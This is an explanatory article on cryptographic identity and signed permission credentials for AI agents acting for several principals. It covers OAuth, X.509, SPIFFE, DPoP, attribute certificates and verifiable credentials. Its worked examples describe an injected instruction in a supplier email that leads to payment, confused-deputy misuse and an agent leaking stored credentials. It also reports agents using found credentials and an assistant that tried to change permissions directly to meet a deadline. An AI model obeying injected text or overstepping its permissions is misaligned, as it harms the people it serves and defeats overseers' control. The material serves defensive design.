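# Cryptographic credentials and signed permission lists for AI agents that act for several principals

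## Agents, principals and signed statements

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It may search a mailbox, query a database, pay an invoice or pass part of a job to another agent. Each action is a request to a system that someone owns, and that system must accept or refuse it. People and ordinary programs usually support such requests with a credential, which is data that proves an identity or a permission. Many credentials are digitally signed, including certificates that tie a name to a cryptographic key, lists of permissions, and delegation chains, which record how authority passed from a person to an agent and from that agent to others. Companies now use these credentials for agents too. It is less certain how well they suit agents, since one agent often works for several people at once, and the text it reads while working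 can change how it uses its legitimate authority.

Developers created 177,436 agent tools between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a count cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources. The count covers public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and services. The share of tools that take actions rose over the period.

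Suppose a company gives its staff one shared assistant. Alice, in finance, may read payroll and pay invoices of up to 5,000 each. Bob, in engineering, may read the code repository and file tickets. The assistant takes requests from both and also reads email from an outside supplier, who has no authority over the assistant.

### How text becomes an action

A language model only produces text. When Alice types a request to pay the supplier's latest invoice, the company's application sends her message to the model, along with a description of each available tool and the inputs it takes. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool, such as mail search, and supplies its inputs. The application runs the search and sends the model the whole conversation again, with the results added at the end. The model then produces either another tool request, perhaps for the payment tool, or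 a final answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes this cycle and the rule behind it, that the model "never runs anything on its own."

The company can check each action between request and execution, but it does not always control that step. Anthropic's servers run web search and a few other tools, usually before the company's application sees any result, so a check inside the application would come too late for those calls.

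The model's context is everything it reads when it chooses its next action: the company's standing instructions, Alice's message, the supplier's email, and the output of earlier tools. In conventional software, a programmer fixes the sequence of calls in advance and keeps it separate from the data. An agent works out its sequence while running, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, and it does so from text that mixes instructions with outside material. The supplier's email can therefore affect what the model does next, as well as supply facts such as an account number. Zhou and Zhang hold that such text may inform a decision but grants no authority. The surrounding system must enforce this rule, because nothing in the cycle above guarantees that the model will follow it.

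### The parties to one call

A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority an action can rest on. Surapani and colleagues arrange the possible parties to a call in five layers. The user, here Alice, is at the top. The second layer is the organisation that deploys the agent. It picks the model, connects the tools, supplies the credentials and sets policy, and it may forbid things that Alice asks for. The third layer is the main agent, which breaks the task into steps. It may start a sub-agent, the fourth layer, for example to match the invoice against past orders. The sub-agent may have its own instructions, memory and credentials. The bottom layer is the service that carries out the operation, such as the payment system or the mail server.

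The assistant needs permission to read the mailbox on the mail server, and the mailbox then supplies it with text that outsiders wrote. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep one record of who passed authority to whom and a separate record of where each piece of content came from and where it can go. The supplier does not appear in the authority record, but its email appears in the content record as soon as the assistant opens it.

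Each step from one party to the next also needs its own permission. Zhou and Zhang use the example of an assistant that prepares a report from a company's records. The assistant needs separate permission to read the records, send them to an outside processing service, share the draft with a reviewing agent, and deliver the finished report. By the same reasoning, Alice's permission to read payroll does not include permission to email it to anyone.

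### What a digital signature shows

A digital signature lets a recipient check a statement without having to trust the channel it came through. The signer has two matching keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, approves three families of algorithm, and the same three steps describe all of them:

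1. The signer combines the message with the private key to produce the signature.
2. The recipient checks the message and signature against the public key.
3. If anyone has altered the message since signing, even by one digit, the check fails.

Most of the approved methods first use a hash function *H* to reduce the message *m* to a short digest, *H*(*m*). The hash function is designed so that nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same digest. The signer computes the signature *s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*)). The recipient computes Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *s*), which returns valid or invalid.

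A valid signature establishes integrity, meaning that the message is the one the signer signed, and it shows which key produced the signature. To establish the message's origin, the recipient must also know who owns that key. NIST observes that anybody with a working key pair could sign a letter and pass it off as the US President's. The signature would still verify. A trusted body can therefore issue a certificate, which is itself a signed statement and binds a public key to its owner. The owner must also have kept the private key secret, because a thief's signatures would verify too. When these conditions hold, the signature provides what security engineers call non-repudiation, meaning that the recipient can show the signed message to a third party as evidence and the signer cannot easily disown it.

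A valid signature doesn't show that a message is true or wise. If an administrator means to sign a statement that Alice may pay invoices of up to 5,000 but types 50,000, the signature is still valid, and stays valid until somebody notices the mistake and withdraws the statement. A signed order to pay a fraudulent invoice also verifies.

### Credentials and the point of enforcement

Authentication establishes who a party is, while authorisation determines whether that party may do a particular thing. Bob can log in to the company's systems and still not be authorised to read payroll. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent may likewise present a valid token yet lack the delegated authority for the specific request it is making.

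A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. Scopes tend to be coarse. A mail permission such as "email.send", one of Surapani and colleagues' examples, specifies neither the recipient nor the task that made the message necessary.

Credentials also differ in what the holder has to show. A bearer token works for whoever holds it. A sender-constrained token works only with proof of a particular private key, so a thief can't use a copied token alone. In practice, many agents use cruder credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the institute's identity specialists, describes people giving agents their own passwords or long-lived API keys, which are fixed secret strings that a program sends with each request. These secrets are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. A service that receives Alice's own password may be unable to tell Alice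 from her assistant, in which case its log will attribute the assistant's actions to her. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it.

A credential has no effect until something checks it. An enforcement point is a component outside the model that permits or refuses each action. NIST's *Glossary* for its guidance on zero trust (the principle that no request is trusted automatically) distinguishes it from the decision point, which applies the relevant policies to decide whether to allow the action. One program can do both. If the model generates a request for a payment of 7,200 on Alice's behalf, the enforcement point compares the sum with her limit of 5,000 and refuses the payment, regardless of the model's earlier input. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's choice of a tool as a proposal that the system must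 still authorise. The limit gives no protection if the assistant also holds a key that lets it reach the payment system without going through the enforcement point.

### OAuth: access without the password

Applications used to need a user's password to access that user's data. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and got far more access than it needed. The user could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. A break-in at any of the applications exposed the password and all the data it protected. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a separate credential with its own scope and lifetime. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning her login.

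Alice could let the assistant use her account at the payment service in the same way. In OAuth terms, Alice is the resource owner, the assistant is the client and the payment service is the resource server. A fourth party, the authorisation server, handles the login and issues the tokens.

1. The assistant asks for Alice's approval, normally by sending her to the authorisation server.
2. Alice logs in there and approves, and the assistant receives a temporary code.
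3. The assistant presents the code to the authorisation server and authenticates itself.
4. The authorisation server checks the code and the assistant's identity, and issues an access token.
5. The assistant sends the token to the payment service along with its request.
6. The payment service validates the token and carries out the request.

Alice's password never reaches the assistant, and the token can carry less authority than Alice has. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a successor to the 2012 standard, was still a working draft in September 2026. It brings later security corrections into one document, calls for short-lived access tokens and recommends sender-constrained ones. The draft matters for agents because MCP follows it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026),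 a NIST concept paper, describes OAuth as MCP's primary method of authorising agents.

OAuth leaves user authentication to a companion protocol, OpenID Connect. OAuth makes its main decision early. As Hardt and colleagues explain, the authorisation server evaluates policy when it creates a token, and if the token spells out the access it allows, the resource server afterwards only has to validate it. This saves a large system much repeated work. Deciding early carries little risk with a conventional client, because a programmer has already settled what the client will do with the token. The assistant, however, may open the supplier's email after receiving its token, and the email could change what it does with the token.

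### Four questions about a request

Now let the payment service receive a request from the assistant to pay the supplier 4,800. The amount is within Alice's limit and the signature on the token verifies. The service might still ask:

1. Who is calling?
2. What may it do?
3. For whom is it acting?
4. Whose instruction caused this action?

Booth and colleagues put similar questions to industry in February 2026. They asked, among other things, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how systems should handle delegation when an agent acts "on behalf of" somebody, and how to limit the damage once hostile text has got through to the model. The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge of the work, has released a summary of the comments and still takes feedback on a rolling basis, but has yet to release a draft project description, according to its page *Software and AI Agent Identity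 and Authorization*.

When the assistant requests the payment of 4,800, the service can authenticate it to confirm who is calling and check the token's scope to see what it may do, provided that the scope is fine enough to express a limit of 5,000 per invoice. It is harder to determine whom the assistant is acting for, because it also serves Bob, who has no permission to make payments. If the credential identifies only the assistant, the service cannot tell a payment for Alice from one that Bob requested. An assistant that pays at Bob's request is then a confused deputy, a program that uses authority from one source to serve a request from another that lacks it.

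Even a token that names Alice does not show whose instruction caused the payment. Alice may have asked the assistant to pay, or she may have asked only for a summary of the day's mail, and the supplier's message contained an injected instruction, a line telling the assistant to pay at once. The payment service can receive the same request in both cases, with the same token and amount.

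## What an identity certificate establishes about an agent

When the assistant asks the payment service to pay 4,800, the service can check who is calling with an identity certificate, which ties a name to a public key. An agent has several parts, however, and other parties behind it, and the name could refer to any of these:

- the model, which an outside provider may train and run
- the software build around the model, with its tools and standing instructions
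- the process, meaning one running copy of that build
- the company that deploys it
- the user it is working for, such as Alice

Specialists have not settled what an agent's identity certificate should name. At a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, two working groups discussed the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, writes that people in the field have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. Sharif, in an individual draft for the IETF, chooses the instance and defines agent identity as a credential that cannot be transferred to another agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent* focuses on who owns the agent, who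 approved it and what identity it uses, rather than on the model. It is also unclear how long an identity should last. Booth and colleagues asked industry whether it should persist or exist only for a particular task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

### Checking an X.509 certificate

X.509 is the standard certificate format, and web browsers rely on it whenever they open a secure connection. Suppose the company runs its own certificate authority, the body that issues certificates, and gives the assistant one that lasts a week. Its main fields might look like this:

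| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Serial number | A number the authority uses for this certificate only |
| Issuer | The company's certificate authority |
| Validity | 1 to 8 December 2026 |
| Subject | "Shared assistant, production" |
| Public key | The assistant's public key and its algorithm |
| Extensions | Permitted uses of the key, other names for the holder, where to check for withdrawal |
| Signature | The authority's signature over everything above |

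The certificate format has no standard field for the model, the system prompt (the company's standing instructions) or the user. An authority can add them in an extension, but this helps only if the payment service's software can read it. Permissions usually go in a separate document, such as an attribute certificate.

When the assistant connects, the payment service checks the certificate as follows:

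1. It builds a chain from the assistant's certificate, through any intermediate authorities, to a root authority that it already trusts.
2. It checks the signature on each certificate in the chain with the public key of the authority above.
3. It checks that every certificate is within its dates and that each authority in the chain had permission to issue certificates.
4. It looks for withdrawal, either in a published list of serial numbers or by asking the authority directly.
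5. It compares the name with the one it expects, and confirms that the key's permitted uses include this one.
6. It makes sure that the caller has the private key, by having the caller sign data that is new to this connection.

The last step is essential because certificates are public and anyone can copy one. If all six checks succeed, they show that the authority tied this name to this key, and that something able to use the private key is on the other end of the connection. They also show that, as of the service's latest information, the authority had not withdrawn the certificate. The service still relies on the authority to have given the certificate to the right software.

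### SPIFFE and the first credential

A newly started process has no credential to identify itself when it requests one. Developers often solve this by putting a password or API key in a configuration file. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that removes the need for that secret. It issues short-lived identity documents to workloads (running pieces of software) based on what they are and where they run, as the trade outlet Forkast explains.

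In SPIRE, the most common implementation, a helper program on each machine first proves the machine's identity to a central server. When the assistant's process asks for an identity, the helper gets details about the process from the operating system or cloud platform, such as the account it runs under and the container image it started from. If these match an entry that an administrator has registered, the server signs a certificate for the process. By default the certificate lasts an hour, and the helper renews it automatically. It is normally an X.509 certificate with the SPIFFE name in an extension, so the payment service can check it like any other X.509 certificate.

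A SPIFFE name consists of a trust domain, here the company, and a path that the company chooses, such as "finance/shared-assistant". The path could include a model version or a user, but the standard requires neither. If the company runs ten copies of the assistant, all ten will usually have the same name.

### Signed descriptions and signed web requests

The supplier has no reason to trust the company's certificate authority, so an agent that deals with other organisations needs some other way to identify itself. In the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in 2025 so that agents from different makers could exchange tasks, each agent publishes an "agent card". The card is a structured file that lists the agent's name, provider, address, skills and the kinds of login it accepts. The provider may sign the card, but the protocol does not require it. To check a signature, the recipient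 puts the card into a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and verifies the signature with the provider's public key.

A signature protects the card from tampering, but the content is still the provider's own description. If the supplier's card says its agent "matches invoices accurately", the signature shows that the supplier made this claim. The supplier could also replace the software behind the card without changing the card.

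Websites have a similar problem with agents that browse and buy. Amazon recently blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, partly because Muse did not identify itself as an agent. Amazon's terms call for agents to identify themselves with a text snippet in each web request. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals* compares this to asking people to state their name at an unwatched door, since any program can send the same text.

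Signed requests are harder to fake. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a fixed place on its own web domain. The agent signs chosen parts of each request, along with the time and an expiry date, and the website fetches the key and checks the signature. The IETF standardised the signing method in 2024 as HTTP Message Signatures and later set up a working group, Web Bot Auth, to adapt it for bots and agents. The signature protects only the parts it covers, so a signature that covers the site's name but not the body of the request doesn't protect the amount or the delivery address. It also identifies only the operator, which may be running agents for millions of customers.

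### Tying a token to a key

A certificate identifies the caller, but the payment service also needs the access token that carries Alice's permission. Mutual TLS and DPoP are two ways to make that token sender-constrained, which means that only a client holding a particular private key can use it.

In TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves that it has the private key. The authorisation server puts a digest of the client's certificate inside the access token. When the assistant uses the token, the payment service computes the digest of the certificate on the current connection and refuses the request if the two digests differ.

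DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, achieves much the same without client certificates, which can be awkward to manage. The token contains a digest *t* of the assistant's public key *P*. With every request the assistant sends the token, the key *P* and a small signed proof. The proof *d* contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a digest of the token. Writing *s* for the signature on *d*, the payment service accepts the token only if

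*H*(*P*) = *t* and Verify(*P*, *H*(*d*), *s*) = valid.

The recipient also checks that the proof is recent and matches this request and this token. It can record each proof's unique number to detect reuse. A thief who has only the token can't produce a new proof. But the proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so it doesn't tie the token to a specific payment amount, such as 4,800 rather than 480.

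NIST recommends DPoP as a defence against many kinds of token theft, for people as well as software. Storing a refresh token, which a client exchanges for new access tokens, beside a short-lived access token can undo this benefit. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that a refresh token stored this way is in effect a long-lived secret.

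### What attestation adds

Neither method shows what software is using the key. Attestation provides evidence about that software. In the hardware version, a security chip or a protected area of the processor records a hash of each component as it loads. It then signs the hashes, together with a random number from the checker, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The checker compares the hashes with those of an approved build. A certificate authority can require this before it issues a certificate, which then shows that the key went to a known build. SPIRE uses a software version, in which it queries the operating system. This is easier to deploy but weaker, because anyone who controls the operating system can falsify the results.

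Attestation covers only what the hardware measures. If the assistant sends its context to a model on a provider's servers, the company can attest its own application, but it needs separate evidence from the provider to know which model replied. The supplier's email enters the context after the software has loaded, so the hashes are the same whether or not the email contains an injected instruction.

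Where an agent runs also matters. NIST notes that many people expect cloud services to offer stronger protections, including this kind of hardware, but it also expects agents to keep running on people's own computers. It advises confining local agents to a hardened environment or a tightly controlled container.

### Keeping keys away from the model

All of these methods depend on the private key staying secret, and a model can disclose anything in its context. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes a test in which the identity company Okta asked an agent to fill in a form for a fictitious business. Nobody asked for passwords, but the agent entered all its stored credentials in a visible field.

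Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose keeping keys in a "wallet", a separate program outside the model's context. Their tokens are capabilities, which both name a resource and permit its use, and each is tied to a particular agent's key. A service can test that tie by sending a random string for the agent to sign. In the safest version of the design, the exchange runs like this:

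1. The service sends the random string to the wallet by a route that bypasses the model.
2. The agent asks the wallet to identify it to the service.
3. The wallet checks the request against its own policy and signs the string.
4. The wallet sends the result straight to the service, and the agent learns only whether it passed.

Subramanian and Sengupta argue that nobody can extract a private key through the context, because no key ever enters it. They also want the wallet to give the same reply to every refused request, so that an agent can't work out the policy by trial and error. Changing that policy would require a second form of confirmation. They concede that a capable model might attack the wallet program itself, but they largely exclude such attacks from the proposal. They report no experiments, so it is not yet known how well a working wallet would resist attacks.

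If the supplier's email persuades the assistant to pay a false invoice, the assistant can request a signature in the normal way, and even a wallet that works perfectly would probably sign. Thakker makes the same point in Help Net Security about proxies, programs that add a credential to an agent's outgoing requests. Thakker calls a proxy that does this for any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions," and would give each agent its own identity at the proxy, with minimal permissions and a list of allowed destinations.

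### When the agent changes and the certificate does not

Suppose the assistant uses a hosted model and the provider switches to a new version, while the company's software, key and certificate stay the same. The certificate still proves that the caller controls the company's key for the shared assistant, but it gives no evidence that the assistant will treat a suspicious invoice as it did before the switch. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, lists a related risk called "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change but its trust level and permissions do not. Naming the model in the certificate would not solve this alone, because the name would be wrong until somebody reissued the certificate. The company would also have to keep the assistant on a fixed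 model version and review its permissions whenever that version changed.

Suppose an administrator deletes a line from the system prompt that required the assistant to ask Alice before paying a new supplier. The identity certificate remains valid and proves the same thing as before. Attestation would reveal the edit if the prompt were part of the measured build, but many applications load their prompts from a database, which the measurement may not cover. The payment service's own limit of 5,000 still applies.

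When one process serves both Alice and Bob, the certificate still proves only that the shared assistant is calling. Mutual TLS doesn't separate the two users, since requests for both can travel over the same connection. The company could run a separate process for each user, with its own name and key, and the payment service could then reject every request from Bob's process. Thakker writes in Help Net Security that an agent doing a job for the business should run under its own identity, while an agent doing a task for one person should also attach that person's identity to each request. Separate processes work less well when one agent acts for several principals within the same task, which Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes can happen.

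If someone copies the instance along with its private key, both instances pass all six checks. The certificate then proves only that the caller is one of the key's holders, and the payment service's log may record the two as one. Withdrawing the certificate stops both, which is useful in an emergency but doesn't reveal which of them made a payment. A key that can't be exported from the hardware gives better protection, because a copy on another machine can't complete the sixth check. If the company makes copies on purpose, SPIRE would issue each one its own certificate under a shared name, so the payment service would need to log the certificate's serial number as well as the name to identify which copy had called.

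### NIST's argument and its ten tenets

Certificates leave many questions about an agent unanswered, but the alternative in many companies is an agent that logs in as its user. In an August 2026 post, NIST argued that this breaks accountability, which matters most in fields such as finance and health care, where a party must not be able to disown a transaction. NIST also said that companies can meet many needs with existing standards, including SPIFFE, OAuth and X.509, and that an agent which exists for minutes should have credentials that expire as quickly. Consumer services are harder because a shop has little or no control over its customers' agents and may not know that it is dealing with one.

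In October, Booth and three co-authors followed this with ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. The system should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and record its actions in a log that the agent can't alter.

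The tenets include the statement that "guardrails alone are insufficient", where guardrails are the training, instructions and filters that steer a model away from harmful actions. NIST does not claim that identity is sufficient either, and says that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, minimal permissions, separate policy and predictable access decisions. It also acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The NCCoE intends to test the tenets in demonstrations for companies and consumers, then publish a practice guide with worked examples.

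Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, says that more respondents to the February concept paper want to extend current standards than want new ones, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

### What identity is good for

The strongest practical reason to give the assistant its own certificate is attribution. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that attribution suffers when an agent borrows an employee's login. Attribution across organisations can also be slow. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026, and that OpenAI linked it to its own test agents only on 20 July. The same article reports that an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, and that the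 agency responsible for the portal did not hear of it until 10 September.

Certificates would not necessarily have shortened either delay. Biometric Update reports that the agents in the Hugging Face case found and used working credentials for Hugging Face's systems. An agent that does this does not need to present its own. Separate identities help most where services refuse callers without one.

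Identity certificates also make it easier to shut an agent down. The company can withdraw the assistant's certificate without affecting Alice's login. This stops the assistant only if the services it calls check for withdrawn certificates or the certificate expires soon. Accountability also requires records. Infosecurity Magazine recommends a named owner and an approval record for each agent, so that investigators can trace a key to the person responsible for it.

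This reduces privacy. Flanagan worries that services could use agent identifiers to link a person's activities across different parts of life, such as managing a medical condition and looking for a new job. A service can often confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it, so certificates that name the user should be the exception outside a company's own systems.

A certificate doesn't show how an agent will behave. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a company assistant whose job was to file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds the assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly, though nobody had told it to and there was no attack. A valid certificate would have identified the assistant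 correctly throughout, but the assistant's permissions would have determined whether the attempt succeeded.

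## Signed lists of permissions and what they leave out

An identity certificate can show the payment service that a request comes from the shared assistant, but not whether the assistant may pay. A signed permission list can show this by naming a holder and stating what the holder may do, with the signature of someone entitled to grant those permissions. The assistant presents the list with its request, and the payment service checks the signature and that the list allows the action.

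### Four records of the same permissions

Security engineers often lay out permissions in an access matrix, with a row for each subject (a person or program that makes requests) and a column for each resource:

| | Payroll | Payment service | Code repository | Ticket system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | pay invoices up to 5,000 each | none | none |
| Bob | none | none | read | file tickets |
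| Supplier | none | none | none | none |

An identity certificate can establish that a caller is Alice, but the list of what she is permitted to do has to come from elsewhere.

An access list is a column, which the service keeps. The payment service's list would have one entry, for Alice. The list never leaves the service, so it needs no signature. An administrator can stop Alice's next payment by deleting her entry.

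A signed permission list is all or part of a subject's row in the access matrix, and the subject carries it. If Alice carries such a list, the payment service doesn't need to store anything about her, but it must know which signers to trust. An administrator can't delete the copies that she or her software already holds.

A capability is a token that grants a single permission. When an assistant asks to read payroll under a permission list, the service searches the list for any line that allows it. An assistant that uses capabilities has to choose which token to present, so each request shows which permission it relies on.

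*SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz et al., 1999) illustrates the appeal of signed permissions with a firewall that guards a US defence network. A full access list would be very long and would need further lists of who may edit which entries, since nobody in the Army should decide who in the Navy gets in. With signed certificates, the firewall could keep one entry, for the Secretary of Defense's key, and work out all other permissions from the certificates that callers present. A company with two users and four services doesn't have these problems, and an ordinary access list at each service may suit it better.

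### X.509 attribute certificates

An attribute certificate is the permission list of the X.509 family. Farrell, Housley and Turner (2010), in *An Internet Attribute Certificate Profile for Authorization*, compare an identity certificate to a passport and an attribute certificate to an entry visa, which usually comes from a different authority and expires sooner. They keep the two documents separate because permissions tend to change before identities do, and because the authority that vouches for names usually doesn't know who may do what.

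The main fields of an attribute certificate are the holder, the issuer, a serial number, a validity period, the attributes and optional extensions. The certificate contains no public key. The attributes can include a role, a group or a security clearance, and a company can define its own, such as a payment limit. One extension restricts the certificate to named services.

The holder field normally contains the issuer and serial number of the holder's identity certificate. The assistant's identity certificate lasts a week and each renewal has a new serial number, so the permission list would stop matching the certificate. The company could put the assistant's name in the field instead, provided that no other authority the service trusts can issue a certificate in that name.

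An attribute authority signs the certificate. Under Farrell and colleagues' rules, it can't also issue identity certificates, which avoids confusion over serial numbers and withdrawals. The payment service then does the checking:

1. It checks the assistant's identity certificate in the usual way.
2. It confirms that the holder field matches that identity.
3. It verifies the attribute authority's signature and that authority's own certificate.
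4. It confirms that its configuration trusts this authority to grant these attributes.
5. It checks the dates and, if the certificate names particular services, that it is one of them.
6. It looks for withdrawal, unless the certificate carries a mark that no such information exists.

### SPKI authorisation certificates

SPKI, short for Simple Public Key Infrastructure, was an experimental design that left names out of the access decision. Ellison and colleagues reduce an authorisation to five fields, which for the assistant could be:

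- **Issuer:** the finance department's key
- **Subject:** the assistant's key
- **Right to delegate:** no
- **Authorisation:** pay invoices, any amount from 0 to 5,000
- **Validity:** 1 to 8 December 2026

The issuer signs the certificate, and the service that receives it checks the signature. An attribute certificate usually links a permission to a name, and the service must then link that name to a key. An attacker who corrupts either the permission authority or the naming authority can therefore gain access. An SPKI certificate links the permission directly to a key. A company may still record who owns the key, but it needs that record only for logs and investigations, so an error in the record doesn't give anyone access.

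The SPKI working group made the right to delegate a yes-or-no setting after considering two alternatives. Some members wanted no control at all, because a holder who may not delegate can still lend out the key or sign requests for somebody else. Others wanted a number that limited how many times a permission could be passed on. The group rejected the number because nobody could predict the right limit, and because it wouldn't restrict how many parties receive the permission at each step. The objection to any control also applies to agents, since an assistant that may not delegate can't issue a valid certificate to a sub-agent but can still forward the sub-agent's requests under its own key.

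### W3C verifiable credentials

A verifiable credential is a more general format for signed claims, such as those in a driving licence or a degree certificate. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains the format and published version 2 in May 2025. An issuer signs the credential, a holder keeps and presents it, and a verifier checks it. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a university that certifies a former student. The credential states its type, issuer and start date, the student's identifier, and the claim that the student attended the university. A proof, usually a digital signature, secures all of this.

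To use the format for permissions, the company would define its own terms, such as "may pay invoices up to", and the payment service's software would have to be able to process them. A credential's holder may not be its subject, as when a parent holds a child's credential, so the payment service needs to check that the caller is entitled to use the credential it presents. An issuer can help by including the subject's public key, so that the payment service can ask the caller to prove control of the matching private key.

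*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes verification, which establishes that a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer, from the verifier's decision to rely on the claims. The format is better suited to describing someone than to handing over authority. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) proposes a separate signed document for delegating authority, called a "delegation grant".

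| | Attribute certificate | SPKI certificate | Verifiable credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Attribute authority | Owner of the issuing key | Any issuer the verifier accepts |
| Recipient | Usually the holder of an identity certificate | Usually a key | A subject with an identifier |
| Permission | Roles, groups or custom attributes | An expression the application defines | Claims in a vocabulary the issuer chooses |
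| Passing it on | Standard advises against chains | Yes or no | Depends on the issuer's vocabulary |
| Withdrawal | Pointer to status information, or none | Online tests that the issuer names | Optional status list |

All three formats work at least partly offline. A payment service that already has the issuer's public key can check the signature, the dates and the caller's key without contacting anyone but the caller. But it can't tell offline whether the issuer has since withdrawn the credential, so it must either refuse the request or accept the risk.

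### A valid list for the shared assistant

Suppose the company's permissions authority signs this list:

```
Issuer:   Company permissions authority
Holder:   Shared assistant, production
Valid:    1 December 2026 to 28 February 2027

Payroll:          read
Payment service:  pay invoices up to 5,000 each
Code repository:  read
Ticket system:    file tickets

Signature: [the authority's signature over everything above]
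```

Bob asks the assistant what a colleague earns. The assistant requests the figure from the payroll service and presents its signed permission list. The signature verifies, the holder matches, the date falls within the validity period and the list allows the assistant to read payroll. Nobody has forged anything or stolen a key, but the service returns a salary it would have refused to give Bob directly.

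The authority made the list by adding Alice's row of the matrix to Bob's. Writing *P* for a set of permissions,

*P*(assistant) = *P*(Alice) ∪ *P*(Bob).

The union keeps every permission but not its source. If the company now lets Alice file tickets as well, the list stays the same, even though the ticket permission could then come from Alice or Bob. The payroll service has only the list, so it can't determine whose permission it is acting on.

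The attribute certificate format does little to prevent this. Farrell and colleagues allow each type of attribute only once in a certificate, though it may have several values, so "finance clerk" and "engineer" would both go under a single role attribute. The encoding also sorts the values, so the order in which an administrator entered them is lost. A role can include the name of the authority that defined it, so the company could mark one role as finance's and the other as engineering's. The certificate would then show the payroll service where the permission came from, but not that Bob was asking.

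Ellison and colleagues recommend one authorisation per certificate, so they would avoid the merged list. An issuer who puts many permissions into one document has to be an authority on all of them, and the document becomes a revealing profile of its holder. Separate certificates for Alice's and Bob's permissions would preserve the source of each, but the assistant would still hold both and could present Alice's certificate while doing Bob's work.

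### When Alice changes jobs

On 15 January, Alice moves from finance to marketing and loses her right to pay invoices, but the assistant's list remains valid for another 44 days. The list was accurate when the authority signed it, and the signature does not depend on Alice's current job.

If a list lasts *V* days, an outdated permission can remain valid for up to *V* days, or about *V*/2 on average if changes are equally likely at any time. The simplest remedy is a small *V*. Farrell and colleagues expect short-lived attribute certificates to last for hours. In many systems that is less time than it takes to publish a withdrawal, so such certificates typically need no withdrawal system. Short lifetimes make the assistant less reliable, because it stops working if the authority is offline for longer than a certificate lasts. The authority must also look up Alice's job at each renewal, or it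 will keep signing the outdated permission.

The alternative is to check the list's status online. Ellison and colleagues describe several methods:

- **Revocation list:** the service consults a dated list of withdrawn certificates.
- **Revalidation:** the service obtains a dated statement that a certificate is still good.
- **One-time check:** the service sends a random number and receives a signed answer containing it, which is good for that decision only.

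SPKI does not allow revocation lists without fixed dates, since an attacker who blocks delivery of the new list could keep a withdrawn certificate in use. A service that has no current list must refuse the request. Verifiable credentials can use a bitstring status list, in which each credential has a numbered position and the bit there shows whether the issuer has withdrawn it. OAuth has token introspection, in which the service checks a token with the authorisation server.

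How fresh the answer must be depends on the possible loss. Ellison and colleagues report the cryptographer Ron Rivest's argument that the party taking the risk should decide, and in commerce this is usually the verifier. The payment service might require a one-time check for every payment, while the ticket system accepts a day-old answer.

Withdrawing the merged list because of Alice would also stop the assistant's work for Bob until the authority issued a replacement. No status check recovers information that the assistant has already obtained. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can remain after the right to read its source has ended, so payroll figures from early January could still be in the assistant's notes in February.

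### When a scope is too broad

Even a current permission can be too coarse. Zhou and Zhang describe the scopes in both MCP and the Agent2Agent protocol as too coarse. In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell write that plain scopes are enough for a request to read a user's profile, but not for a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant.

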